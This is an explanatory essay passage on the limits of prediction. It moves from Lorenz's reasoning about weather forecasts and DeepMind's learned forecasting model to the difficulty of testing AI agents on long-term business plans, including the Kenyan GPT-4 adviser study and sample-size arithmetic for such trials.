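There does seem to be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect one, which is that errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones. If errors of every size doubled daily, better measurements could always extend the forecast. But suppose an error takes four days to spread to a large storm system from features half its size, two days to spread to those features from ones half their size, and so on. The total, 4 + 2 + 1 + …, never exceeds eight days, so even precise measurements of the smallest features couldn't extend the storm's forecast beyond that.

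Day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes appears to be predictable at most about two weeks ahead. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that measuring the starting conditions ten times as accurately would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. The limit for hurricanes may differ, and seasonal averages can be predicted further ahead.

DeepMind's model improved forecasts without tenfold better measurements. It learned patterns from decades of past weather and takes far less computation to run than conventional models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Forecasters were therefore not yet making full use of the information they had. This supports the view that a learned approximation can replace an enormous calculation, and counts against any claim that forecasts of a few days had already reached the limit of predictability.

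Conventional forecasts had been improving by about one day per decade, so an extra day is a large advance, and it can give a city more time to evacuate. But if the limit is two weeks, there can be only a few more such gains, however good the models become. The weather supports both views, because better methods still improve forecasts several days ahead but cannot overcome the limit on prediction several weeks ahead. Nobody knows how far ahead the corresponding limit lies for a company or a country.

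### Plans that pay off after years

There is no controlled test of AI agents carrying out plans whose rewards arrive after months or years. The closest is a 2023 experiment with an AI adviser rather than an AI manager. Nicholas Otis and colleagues studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya, gave a random selection of them access to an adviser based on GPT-4, and followed their results over the next few months. On average, access made no difference, because owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been struggling lost. The model is now very old, and most of its advice concerned everyday problems.

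A test of strategy would need more companies and more time. Suppose researchers randomly assign companies to follow either an AI system's plan or their own. Suppose also that the AI's plan adds 2 percentage points to annual profit growth, and that chance makes this growth vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 1,600 companies in each group if the test lasted one year, and about 320 if it lasted five. The longer test needs fewer companies because the plan's benefit grows in proportion to time, while the random variation grows only with the square root of time.

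A five-year trial would also describe a system that nobody used any more if time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, because they would grow about 100,000-fold in that time. Researchers could avoid the wait by giving an agent only the information available in, say, 2010 and asking it to plan from there. But a model trained on later text may already contain information about what happened, and historical records show only the results of decisions that people actually made.
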